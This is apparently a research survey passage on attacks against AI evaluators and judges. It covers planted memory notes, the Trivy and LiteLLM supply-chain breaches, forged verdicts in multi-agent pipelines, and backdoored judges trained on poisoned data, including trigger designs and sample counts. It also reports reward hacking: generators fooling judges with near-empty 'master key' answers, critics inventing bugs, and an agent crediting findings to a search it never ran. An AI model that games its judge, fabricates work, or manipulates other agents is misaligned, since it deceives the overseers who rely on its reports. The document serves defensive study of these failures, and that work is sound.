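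If a planted note in the reviewer's memory caused the approval, an investigator who reran the review without the pull request's description would get the same result and might blame the model. The rerun has to clear the memory too. If the reviewer then rejects the change, the investigator can find the note responsible by restoring half the notes at a time. With 1,000 notes and one planted note, this takes about ten steps, each needing several runs because verdicts vary. A log of the notes retrieved for each review would narrow the search to a handful. Unlike poisoned training data, a planted note does not change the model's weights, so deleting it removes the cause. The operator would still have to recheck every change the reviewer approved under the false rule.

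The simplest protection is to keep the rubric with the project's accepted code, out of any store that the reviewer can write to, and limit the reviewer's memory to facts about the project. When external documents must share a store with internal ones, Ahad and colleagues attach a permanent label to each external document and strip out its instructions when it is retrieved. This blocked 107 of 110 attacks that carried over from one session to the next. But if an agent summarises a labelled document and saves the summary, the summary lacks the label, and the system treats any false rule in it as internal.

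## Compromised third-party evaluators and forged verdicts

Clean inputs, tools and memory don't help if somebody else controls the evaluator. Many teams rent an evaluator or install one that another organisation maintains, and an attacker who breaches that supplier can change the evaluator's behaviour for every customer. An attacker can also forge a verdict and send it to the pipeline in the evaluator's name, without compromising the evaluator itself.

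### The Trivy takeover

Trivy, the security scanner taken over in the hackerbot-claw campaign, contains no AI model. Its owner, Aqua Security, releases it as open source, and thousands of organisations run it automatically to check their software for known vulnerabilities.

On 28 February 2026, hackerbot-claw opened a pull request that made one of Trivy's automated jobs run outside code. This was about two hours before an AI reviewer at ambient-code refused hackerbot-claw's instructions. The Trivy job exposed a token with broad permissions over the project, and Sharma found that 19 minutes later the attacker was using it. The attacker made the repository private, renamed it, replaced it with an empty one and deleted years of releases.

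Aqua Security disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that on 19 March the attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy through the project's own release system. The attacker also redirected nearly all of the 77 version labels on the GitHub component that many projects use to run Trivy, so a project set to use a 2022 release received code written that month. Aqua contained the attack after about three hours, although the altered component remained available until the next morning. On 22 March, the attacker regained access and published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software.

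The malicious component copied passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from the customer's machine, then ran the ordinary scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua reports no false scan results, which suggests that the attacker did not change the scanner's verdicts. The attacker could have done so, however, because they controlled the script that ran both the theft and the scan.

One victim was LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes an application's requests to many companies' AI models. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its contents. On 24 March, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that they stayed up for about 40 minutes.

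SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports security company CloudSEK's estimate that the LiteLLM releases affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated pipelines. CloudSEK reconstructed who was exposed to produce these figures, and it calls for independent verification. The scanner also had direct victims. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns that anyone who downloaded the affected Trivy versions from Docker Hub between 19 and 23 March may have lost credentials.

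### What Trivy implies for AI evaluators

Like Trivy, AI reviewers are often distributed as a GitHub component with a version label or as a service on the supplier's machines. A similar breach could give an attacker control of an AI reviewer in thousands of projects at once. The attacker might still prefer to steal credentials, which are useful immediately and easy to sell. A false approval helps only an attacker with a particular bad change to get through.

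False verdicts would be harder to spot from an AI reviewer than from a conventional scanner such as Trivy. The scanner normally gives the same result each time it checks the same code against the same list of flaws, so a suspicious customer can compare its results with those of an older copy. An AI reviewer's verdicts vary between runs. An attacker who controlled the reviewer could make it overlook one type of flaw for one customer, and the missed flaws would look like ordinary errors. A dishonest supplier could do the same, and investigators would have no break-in to discover.

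Aqua advises customers to request a component by its full commit hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, because an attacker can point a version label at different code but can't change the contents without changing the hash. Aqua's own commercial product was unaffected because it adopts code from the open-source version late and only after a security review. Both precautions suit software that the customer downloads, but the customer can't lock the contents of a model that the supplier runs. The customer can still test the reviewer by mixing changes with known flaws into its normal work and tracking how many it catches, although this would probably miss an attack aimed at one narrow type of flaw.

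### Accepting a verdict from whatever answers

Projects that used Trivy's version labels ran whatever code the label pointed to. A pipeline can treat verdicts the same way. In the code-review example, the merge rule might wait for the word "approve" from the review step, and any process that answers at that step can supply it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, describe this as identity by position. Let a be the reviewer and p the process that answers in its place. A secure pipeline would accept p as a only if

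verify(p, a) = 1

meaning that p has proved it holds a credential belonging to a. According to Bappy and colleagues, current agent frameworks skip this check and accept any p that responds in the right place. Retries add an opening. If the reviewer fails to answer, the pipeline calls the same position again without checking that the same agent replies.

Platforms such as GitHub check which account gave an approval, but an attacker who has stolen the account's credentials passes that check. This happened at LiteLLM in October 2026, in a separate attack from the one in March. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the October attack to a key for LiteLLM's system for running AI agents. LiteLLM accidentally published the key in May, then removed the file containing it but never cancelled the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to get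 a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and then stole tokens from two engineers.

Releases normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. On 21 October, the attacker started a release as one engineer and approved it as another. By then, the release system was taking its code from a lookalike project, "Berri-AI" instead of the genuine "BerriAI" (The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026). The malicious version was on PyPI for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

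The forged approval came from a person's account, but a gate that counts approvals from an AI reviewer's account is open to the same attack. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the approval rule. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave a less suspicious log. The stricter rule might therefore have made the attack easier to notice without preventing it.

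### Forged verdicts in a ten-agent pipeline

Bappy and colleagues published the most direct experiment on forged verdicts in August 2026. They began with 147 recorded runs of AI agents, none involving an attacker, in which people had labelled 836 errors. In 108 of these runs, they found 452 errors that an attacker could trigger, that recurred at the same point in different runs, and that spoiled later steps. They sorted these errors into four types of weakness.

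The recordings are better evidence of missing checks than of attacks. Bappy and colleagues assigned 131 errors in 77 runs to agent substitution, but they describe agents repeating failed tool calls without confirming that the same endpoint had replied. This was most common in a set of programming tasks that used only one agent. One of their examples of injection is an agent that credited its findings to a search it had never run, which is fabrication by the model. They also conclude from the perfect security scores of all 147 runs that existing evaluations miss these weaknesses. But nobody had attacked the systems, so the scores may have been reasonable.

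The team built a pipeline of ten agents. An orchestrator assigned the work, a planner divided it up, and an analyst, a coder and two researchers carried it out. A reviewer checked that the work followed the plan, and a critic checked its consistency and confidence. A summariser wrote the final answer and a validator checked it. The team ran the whole pipeline on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in turn, for a total of 1,080 runs with an attack and 90 without. The paper reports 20 tasks, but these totals fit 30. Accuracy without an attack was 80%.

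| Attack | What the attacker controlled | What counted as success | Success rate across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | Text that an agent retrieved | The text passed through at least two agents unflagged | 61–72% |
| Forged verdicts | False plans, and false verdicts from the reviewer and critic | The orchestrator acted on them without verification | 79–83% |
| Plan hijacking | False signals that the task was complete | The agents followed less than half of the plan | 81–86% |
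| Substitution | Up to two of three agents working in parallel | Later agents accepted the false output and passed it on | 76–78% |

The paper's text calls injection the most effective attack, but injection had the lowest success rate of the four. It did cause the largest fall in final accuracy, which may be what the researchers meant. The success rates don't support a firm ranking because the researchers defined success differently for each attack, such as getting text past two agents or making a pipeline abandon half its plan.

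The pipeline rarely recovered once an attack had succeeded. The highest recovery rate was 22%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under substitution, and every model recovered less than 10% of the time under injection and plan hijacking. Substitution reduced accuracy less than the other attacks because the review agents filtered out some of the false output. Forged verdicts undermine this filtering because the attacker supplies the reviewer's and critic's answers.

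### Whether the architecture or the model is at fault

Bappy and colleagues argue that these weaknesses come from the pipeline's architecture and that changing the model makes little difference. If they are right, operators should focus on checks between agents rather than on better models.

To support the claim, they report that success rates varied by at most 7 percentage points between models but by 25 points between injection and plan hijacking. But the published range for injection is 61% to 72%, a gap of 11 points, so the larger difference is a little over twice the smaller one, not roughly four times as they state. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of architecture, because every run used the same pipeline. A fair test would add one of the missing checks, or rearrange the agents, and measure how far the success rate fell.

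The paper also makes the argument formally. In simplified notation, the probability that an attack succeeds is

S(G, M) = Pr[B(m) = 0]

where G is the pipeline, M is the model, m is a message between agents, and B(m) is 1 if the message would pass the check that the pipeline lacks. M does not appear on the right-hand side, so Bappy and colleagues conclude that replacing the model leaves S unchanged. But the model writes many of the messages, so it affects how often one would fail the check. It also affects what the next agent does with a bad message, which the formula ignores. The equation therefore assumes the conclusion it is supposed to prove.

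Three models are also too few to show that the choice of model hardly matters, and these three differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most robust under every attack and GPT-5 mini the least, even though GPT-5 mini was the more accurate of the two without an attack.

The BAD-ACTS benchmark showed much larger differences between models. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025) simulated five teams of agents: a travel-booking service, a personal assistant, a financial newspaper, a small software company and a debating group. They told one agent to keep doing its job while manipulating the others into one of 238 harmful actions, such as deleting files or adding a vulnerability to code. They excluded cases where the hostile agent could perform the action itself.

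The hostile agent's success rate ranged from 40.1% with Qwen3 to 81.7% with Llama 3.1 70B. It was 75.5% with GPT-4.1 and 62.4% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Nöther and colleagues compared the hostile agent with two weaker attackers on six of their eight models. One attacker could add an instruction to the user's request, and the other could only change what a tool returned.

| Model | Hostile agent | Instruction in the user's request | Corrupted tool output |
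|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 67.6% | 52.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 70B | 81.7% | 64.1% | 30.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 58.7% | 57.8% | 37.7% |
| Command-R | 48.6% | 35.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% | 60.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3 | 40.1% | 40.6% | 37.6% |

A hostile agent in the team usually did more harm than injected text, probably because it could adapt its arguments to the conversation while the other attackers used one fixed message. The scoring also favoured the hostile agent, because every agent in a team took a turn in that role and the published rate counts an action if any of them caused it. An attacker who controlled only the code reviewer, for example, would probably succeed less often. The tool figures leave out the debating group, which had no tools.

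Architecture may have affected the results in BAD-ACTS. With Qwen3, a hostile agent succeeded 13.0% of the time in the debating group, where agents spoke in a fixed order, and 94.6% of the time in the travel service, where any agent could message any other. The two teams also had different tools and target actions, so the way they communicated may explain only part of the gap. Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of tool poisoning better separated the effects of model and framework, and found that the choice of model mattered far more.

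How much a more capable model helps probably depends on the attack. In the pipeline experiment, success rates varied between models by 11 points for injection, about 4 for forged verdicts and 2 for substitution. A capable model can often recognise an injected instruction because it looks out of place. A forged approval in the correct format may look exactly like a real one, so a better model has no extra information to detect it with. The evidence for this pattern is thin because it comes from only three models, but the pattern makes sense and suggests that the architectural argument is strongest for impersonation.

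### What signed verdicts can stop

Bappy and colleagues recommend that agents prove their identity cryptographically and that pipelines require agreement from several agents, though they tested neither remedy.

With a digital signature, the evaluator's side holds a secret key and the gate holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. For work x and verdict r, the evaluator's side sends r with the signature

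s = Sign(secret key, h(x), r, t)

Here h(x) is a fingerprint of the work and t is a number used only once. The gate rejects the verdict if any of these values has changed. The fingerprint stops an attacker from attaching an old approval to new code, and t stops the attacker from reusing an approval after the reviewer has changed its verdict on the same code. An impostor can't produce a valid signature because it doesn't have the key.

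Signatures help only if something checks them. Customers' pipelines ran the attacker's versions of Trivy's component even though these lacked the GitHub signatures that the genuine versions carried.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the verdict is right. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious October release. The company has since stopped using a stored signing key, so attackers have one less key to steal, but an attacker who controlled the release system could still use it to sign anything. Similarly, a wrong approval from a deceived reviewer or a false one from a breached supplier would get a genuine signature. If a hijacked reviewer can read its own key, the attacker can copy it and sign approvals long after the operator has cleaned up the reviewer. The key should therefore be kept in a separate step that signs only the verdict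 on the change under review.

### What quorum rules can stop

A quorum rule requires approval from at least k of n evaluators. If f of them are hostile, they can't approve bad work by themselves as long as f is less than k. They can't block good work by themselves as long as the n − f honest ones are enough to reach k. Both conditions hold when

f < k ≤ n − f

To withstand one hostile evaluator, an operator therefore needs at least three evaluators and a rule that two must approve.

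This calculation assumes that honest evaluators are always right. Suppose instead that each honest one wrongly approves a bad change 10% of the time, independently of the others, and that a hostile one always approves it. The bad change then passes this often:

| Rule | All evaluators honest | One evaluator hostile |
|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator | 10% | 100% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 19% |
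| All three must approve | 0.1% | 1% |

Under the two-of-three rule, one hostile member makes the panel worse than a single honest evaluator, because a mistake by either of the others is enough to produce a wrong verdict. Requiring all three approvals protects much better against bad changes, but it lets one hostile evaluator block every change. That protection is also weaker than these figures suggest, because AI judges tend to make the same mistakes.

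One attacker may control several of the accounts or positions that a quorum counts. LiteLLM's relaxed rule required two engineers, and the attacker had tokens from both. In the pipeline experiment, the strongest substitution attack replaced two of three parallel agents, enough to win a majority vote. Each evaluator needs its own credential, and no single account should be able to use two of them or switch off the quorum rule. Evaluators can also share a weak point outside their accounts. If three models from different companies receive their work through one gateway, an attacker who controls the gateway could alter all three verdicts before anyone signs them.

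Signatures and quorums can't identify a legitimate agent that has turned hostile, so Nöther and colleagues tried adding a "guardian" agent. It reads the messages between agents and stops the run if one seems to be acting against the others. The guardian cut the hostile agent's success rate by 27% to 63%, depending on the model, with no significant loss of quality in runs without an attacker. The reduction was smallest with GPT-4.1, where the hostile agent still succeeded about 55% of the time. The guardian is also an evaluator, so an attacker could try to deceive, hijack or impersonate it.

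## Evaluators backdoored through their training data

A signature shows which evaluator gave a verdict, but that evaluator may have learned to favour somebody's work. An attacker who can alter some of an evaluator's training examples can give it a backdoor that makes it award top marks to anything containing the attacker's trigger.

### How a judge learns to reward a trigger

Developers often build a specialised judge by fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training on a narrower set of examples. Each example pairs a piece of work x with the score r that it deserves, usually along with a rubric and written feedback. The attacker adds a trigger t to some of the work and changes its score to the maximum:

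(x, r) becomes (x + t, r_max)

The poisoned examples all contain the trigger and have the same score regardless of quality, so the judge learns to rely on the trigger. The clean examples still teach it to judge ordinary work on its merits. Once the judge is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to their own submissions.

The trigger can be a rare word, a writing style or a type of sentence. It contains no instruction for a prompt injection filter to detect.

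A backdoored judge can also corrupt models trained on its rewards. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the trigger's effect carries over to those models.

### What BadJudge found

In *BadJudge*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first formal study of backdoors in AI judges. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 100,000 examples to score answers from 1 to 5. They also trained a second model, representing the attacker's product, to include the backdoor's trigger in every answer. Its answers to 80 test questions were poor, with average scores between 1.3 and 2.4 from an unpoisoned judge.

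The researchers compared three levels of access. In web poisoning, the attacker publishes text that ends up in the training data, but the attacker can't choose the score it gets. A malicious annotator controls both the text and the score. In weight poisoning, the attacker supplies a finished model and controls everything, including which examples to poison. The table shows the average score before and after the attack, with 10% of the training data poisoned.

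| Access | Rare word | Biblical style | Unusual sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Malicious annotator | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Weight poisoning | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

The paper's headline figure for web poisoning is a 20% inflation of scores, which appears to be the rare word's gain of about one point, a fifth of the five-point scale. The other two triggers slightly lowered the score, and even the rare word produced the top score for only one answer in 80. The test also favored the attacker, because Tong and colleagues put the trigger only in examples that already had the top score, reasoning that an attacker would publish very good work. A real attacker could not be sure that every example would score so well.

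With full access, poisoning 1% of the data was enough to triple the score, from 1.4 to 4.6, according to the main text. The appendix instead gives a rise from 2.03 to 4.54, slightly more than double. Either way, the judge gave a bad model top marks on more than three-quarters of the questions.

The poisoned judge sometimes behaved abnormally on clean answers too. In the appendix, its agreement with GPT-4o mini on these answers fell from 45% to 22.5% at 1% poisoning but did not change at 10%. An operator who tracked this agreement might have noticed a problem.

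Tong and colleagues also attacked other kinds of judge, poisoning 10% of each one's training data. A judge that picks the better of two answers chose the attacker's 95% of the time, up from 22.5%, when the trigger was a rare word and the attacker had full access. The other two triggers failed against it. A filter meant to catch toxic prompts let 82.9% of them through, up from 45.0% before the attack, according to the detailed results, though the abstract gives 89%. A model that ranks documents for a search system put the poisoned document first for 96.9% of queries, versus 0.7% in the clean comparison.

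### Why averaging two judges can remove a backdoor

The best defence in the study was model merging, which combines two models by averaging their weights. Developers already use it to make one judge that can both score single answers and compare pairs. If θ₀ is the weights of the shared starting model, and Δ_A and Δ_B are the changes that fine-tuning made to each copy, the merged judge is

θ = θ₀ + ½Δ_A + ½Δ_B

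Tong and colleagues explain that averaging the two judges dilutes the backdoor. Both judges have learned to assess quality, so that ability should largely survive. A change made to only one judge is halved, which may leave the trigger too weak to override evidence of poor quality. Both judges in this test had backdoors, but one had learned to give a high score and the other to pick an answer, so the backdoors probably did not fully reinforce each other.

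The table shows how often the rare word got the attacker's preferred verdict before and after merging.

| Access | Scoring judge, before | Scoring judge, merged | Pairwise judge, before | Pairwise judge, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | 1.25% | 1.25% | 31.2% | 46.2% |
| Malicious annotator | 25.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Weight poisoning | 93.8% | 0% | 95.0% | 58.8% |

The paper emphasises the fall in the attack success rate to 0%, but that result applies only to scoring. When the merged judge compared pairs, the strongest attack still worked more than half the time. Either dilution doesn't fully explain the effect of merging, or the pairwise backdoor was strong enough to survive at half strength.

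An attacker who expects merging can design a backdoor to survive it. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in models that classify text. Merging cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, but one designed this way still worked about 92% to 100% of the time across four merging methods. The attacker had to supply a complete model, so merging remains useful against poisoned training examples, but it is riskier when one of the models comes from a stranger. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which several harmless-looking models became backdoored when combined.

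Further fine-tuning on clean data also worked fairly well, cutting the success rate of the strongest attack on the scoring judge from 93.8% to 6.25%. Detection was much harder. A tool that looks for out-of-place words flagged 94% of the answers containing the rare word, but also 82.5% of clean ones. Another method, which looked for contradictions between the judge's written feedback and its score, flagged clean answers more often than poisoned ones.

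Comparing the judge's scores with those of a second judge trained on different data may be a better way to detect a backdoor. GPT-4o mini gave the attacker's answers an average of about 1.6 in the test where the poisoned judge gave them 4.9. Unpoisoned judges also disagree with each other, but a three-point gap that consistently favours the same author would be worth investigating.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

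*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much training data an attacker must control to backdoor a model. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor at every size, while 100 did not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the data, which would protect large models because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

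The implanted backdoor simply made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. A judge's backdoor has to be more specific, favouring one party while still producing sensible verdicts. The poisoning also took place during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and the team did not show that such a backdoor would survive the later stages that turn a model into a useful assistant. A different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, almost disappeared when the team put the model through a simulated version of that later training.

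In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of three small models, then trained the models on clean data to work as command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, it worked on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, but on only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string planted in the task. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

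The ordinary trigger is worrying for evaluators because it can appear in the material under review without anyone planting it there. A backdoored reviewer could, in principle, respond to a particular project's name whenever it reviewed that project's code. But poisoning 0.1% of the data took about half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish but far too few to teach it a useful action that survives later training. The attack worked better on larger models, so it could be more effective at sizes that Hu and colleagues could not afford to test.

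An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. In a summary of the 250-document study, Anthropic argues that this has always been the main obstacle, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for poison posted as comments on other people's websites. They simulated each step on a sample of crawled pages:

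- 3.4% of the pages had comments
- 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text
- 5.5% of those pages passed the filters for language and quality

Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take about 190,000 randomly chosen pages. Only about 6,500 of those would have comments, and an attacker could skip the rest. The estimate assumes that the websites accept the comments and that a crawler later visits the pages. Graf and colleagues also found that later fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues saw the opposite trend. Graf's poison was meant to make models prefer one company over another, and the largest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters, so the two results don't settle what happens at full scale.

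### A judge trained on 20,000 examples

Fine-tuning is a more direct way to corrupt a judge because the datasets are much smaller and the examples already contain verdicts. Suppose a company fine-tunes its code reviewer on 20,000 past changes, each marked "approve" or "reject". An attacker could poison 1% of the dataset by altering 200 of them.

Tong and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples, so their 1% poisoning rate meant about 1,000 poisoned examples. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, copying that attack here would also take about 1,000, or 5% of the data. But Tong and colleagues did not test lower rates, so the minimum could be much smaller. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger, and needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples for a success rate above 80%. That range hardly changed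 as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that 20 to 50 examples were enough to teach several models to reply with one word of agreement.

Fifty to 90 examples would be 0.25% to 0.45% of the company's data. An approval is also a short, fixed answer, so 200 examples would probably be plenty for an attacker who controlled both the changes and the verdicts.

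An outside contributor controls only the changes they submit. They could submit 200 good changes, each containing a harmless-looking trigger, and let the maintainers approve them honestly. This would take a lot of work, and it corresponds to web poisoning, the weakest attack in BadJudge.

A hired annotator is better placed to poison the data. If 20 people each label 1,000 changes, one of them could poison 200 examples by falsifying a fifth of their own labels. Having a second person label a sample would probably expose that many false verdicts, but 50 would be only 5% of the annotator's work and could pass for ordinary mistakes. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of poisoning data this way less than the feasibility of poisoning web data.

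An employee who manages the dataset, or a company that sells it, could change 200 entries directly. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) assumes an attacker of this kind, a data supplier who contributes a small part of the training set and does not control the training. Someone who publishes a ready-made judge has more control, because customers may never see its training data.

BadJudge suggests, as a real-world example, that an attacker could corrupt a judge trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, by poisoning 2,400 questions and 900 votes. Visitors can supply both, but the predicted success rate of 98.75% comes from the test with full access, in which the attacker also chooses which training examples to alter.

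The company can make this kind of poisoning harder by recording who supplied each example and limiting how many each person can supply. If it finds a backdoor, it could also use those records to identify other examples to remove before retraining.

### No known case in use

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a backdoored evaluator in real use. The known cases are laboratory experiments, such as BadJudge and a peer-review manipulation test in *AutoBackdoor* (2025), which used 2,247 papers and their reviews.

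The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because a backdoor is hard to find without knowing the trigger and few operators are likely to look for one. But attackers have less reason to poison training data, because they have to do it long before they benefit and retraining may undo it. Someone who wants a false approval today can instead try a misleading description and revise it within minutes. Many code reviewers also run on general models whose developers keep their fine-tuning data private. An outsider could reach those models' training only through the public web, where BadJudge found that attackers had the least control over the verdict.

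## Reward hacking: when training pays for bad judgment

Ordinary training can corrupt a judge's verdicts without an attacker, unlike a backdoor, which somebody has to plant. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, including mistakes that the reward fails to penalise. A model trained on a judge's scores can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. The judge hasn't changed in this case, but it is being deceived, much as it might be by an outsider. If the judge is the model being trained, a badly designed reward can teach it to invent faults or approve everything. It is then misaligned, because the fault is in its own policy, the way it has learned to respond.

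### Generators that learn what a judge overrates

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run that revealed the problem to the researchers. They were training a model to answer questions, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, used the question and a correct reference answer to decide whether each response matched. During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had stopped answering and wrote only the stock phrases that usually introduce a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

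The team then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten near-empty responses, some of them a single punctuation mark. They called these responses "master keys" because they worked on so many judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
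| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned as a judge | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added examples of empty answers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row shows Zhao and colleagues' fix. They cut off 20,000 model responses after the first sentence, labelled them wrong and added them to the judge's training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on 160,000 graded answers had already removed most of the problem, so the extra examples changed the average very little. They improved the worst case more, which matters more in training because a generator needs only one response that fools the judge. The judge's agreement with human graders hardly changed.

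Other remedies were less dependable. Asking the judge to reason step by step and vote over five attempts lowered the 72B model's average to 50.9% but raised the 7B model's to 40.4%. Hiding the question, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, cut the 72B model's rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. This suggests the judge had been solving the problem and comparing its own answer with the reference. But on general reasoning problems, where a judge often needs to see the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

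Developers can now train against these particular responses, but similar weaknesses remain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes a search for tokens tailored to each judge. The tokens it found pushed the rate of false approvals above 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper limit, and more realistic tokens reached at most 58%. The review also reports that, in up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns fooled judges that write out their reasoning, while models that only classify an answer as right or wrong stayed robust.

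A generator can also learn to produce wrong answers that look like careful work. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training a small model on a judge's preferences raised its pass rate with that judge from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Rewarding exact matches with the right answer instead raised accuracy by about three percentage points and barely changed the judge's pass rate. A panel of judges would have offered little protection. After one round of training, judges from three model families all accepted 255 answers that they had not all accepted before, and 117 of those had previously convinced none of them.

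A weaker generator can learn to fool a stronger judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, given enough training, learned patterns that fooled GPT-4.1. The same study found that judges that reason before scoring generally trained better models than those that don't, so a judge can be useful for training and still be exploitable.

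In training runs described in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code until the judge passed them by mistake. Adding a check on style stopped this. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) warns that a model can raise its score by praising its own output, and bases part of the reward on fixed rules that the judge cannot influence.

A judge's error rate is a poor guide to how exploitable it is. Random errors give a generator little to learn from, but it could learn to repeat a wrong answer that the judge accepts on many questions. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested this by keeping the rate of false approvals fixed while varying the number of questions, out of 64, on which the judge accepted the same wrong answer. Sharing a wrong answer across questions suppressed reward hacking in some conditions and amplified it in others.

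### Critics paid to find faults

OpenAI had the opposite problem with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that wrote critiques of code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid contractors to hide bugs in ChatGPT's answers and rate critiques of the altered code. They then trained the critic to earn high ratings. It caught more of the hidden bugs than experienced programmers paid to review the code, but it also reported more bugs that did not exist. The tested models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

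McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining. Their system generated 28 candidate critiques, scored each by its predicted rating plus a bonus for every passage it criticised, and chose the highest scorer. A larger bonus produced more complete critiques but also more false claims. They did not know which balance would be best for training other models. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

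A simple model shows how the reward sets this balance. Suppose a critic earns a for reporting a real fault, loses c for reporting a false one and gets nothing for staying silent. If it suspects a fault that is real with probability p, reporting it earns on average

pa − (1 − p)c

This is positive when

p > c / (a + c)

With a = 1 and c = 0.25, the threshold is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%, so the critic gains by reporting suspicions that are wrong almost four times in five. With c = 0, the threshold is zero, so it gains by reporting everything that has any chance of being a fault. If a change has 20 suspicious lines, each with a 5% chance of a real fault, a critic with c = 0 reports all 20 and produces 19 false alarms on average, while a critic with c = 0.25 reports none.

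The right threshold for users is usually higher, because they have to check every comment. Trębacz and colleagues include this cost in their formula for when OpenAI's reviewer should comment. If S is the benefit of a correct finding, V the cost of checking it and F the harm of a false alarm, a comment is worth making when

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

When S = 1 and V and F are both 0.25, this is 40%. A critic trained with the 20% threshold would fill its reviews with comments that do users more harm than good.

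Both thresholds assume that the grader can recognise a false fault. If it can't, a critic can get the reward a by inventing one. If the grader catches a share d of invented faults, the average reward for each is (1 − d)a − dc, which is positive until d reaches a / (a + c). With a = 1 and c = 0.25, the critic gains by inventing faults unless the grader catches at least 80% of them. A heavier penalty lowers the share the grader must catch, but it also discourages the critic from reporting real faults when it is unsure.

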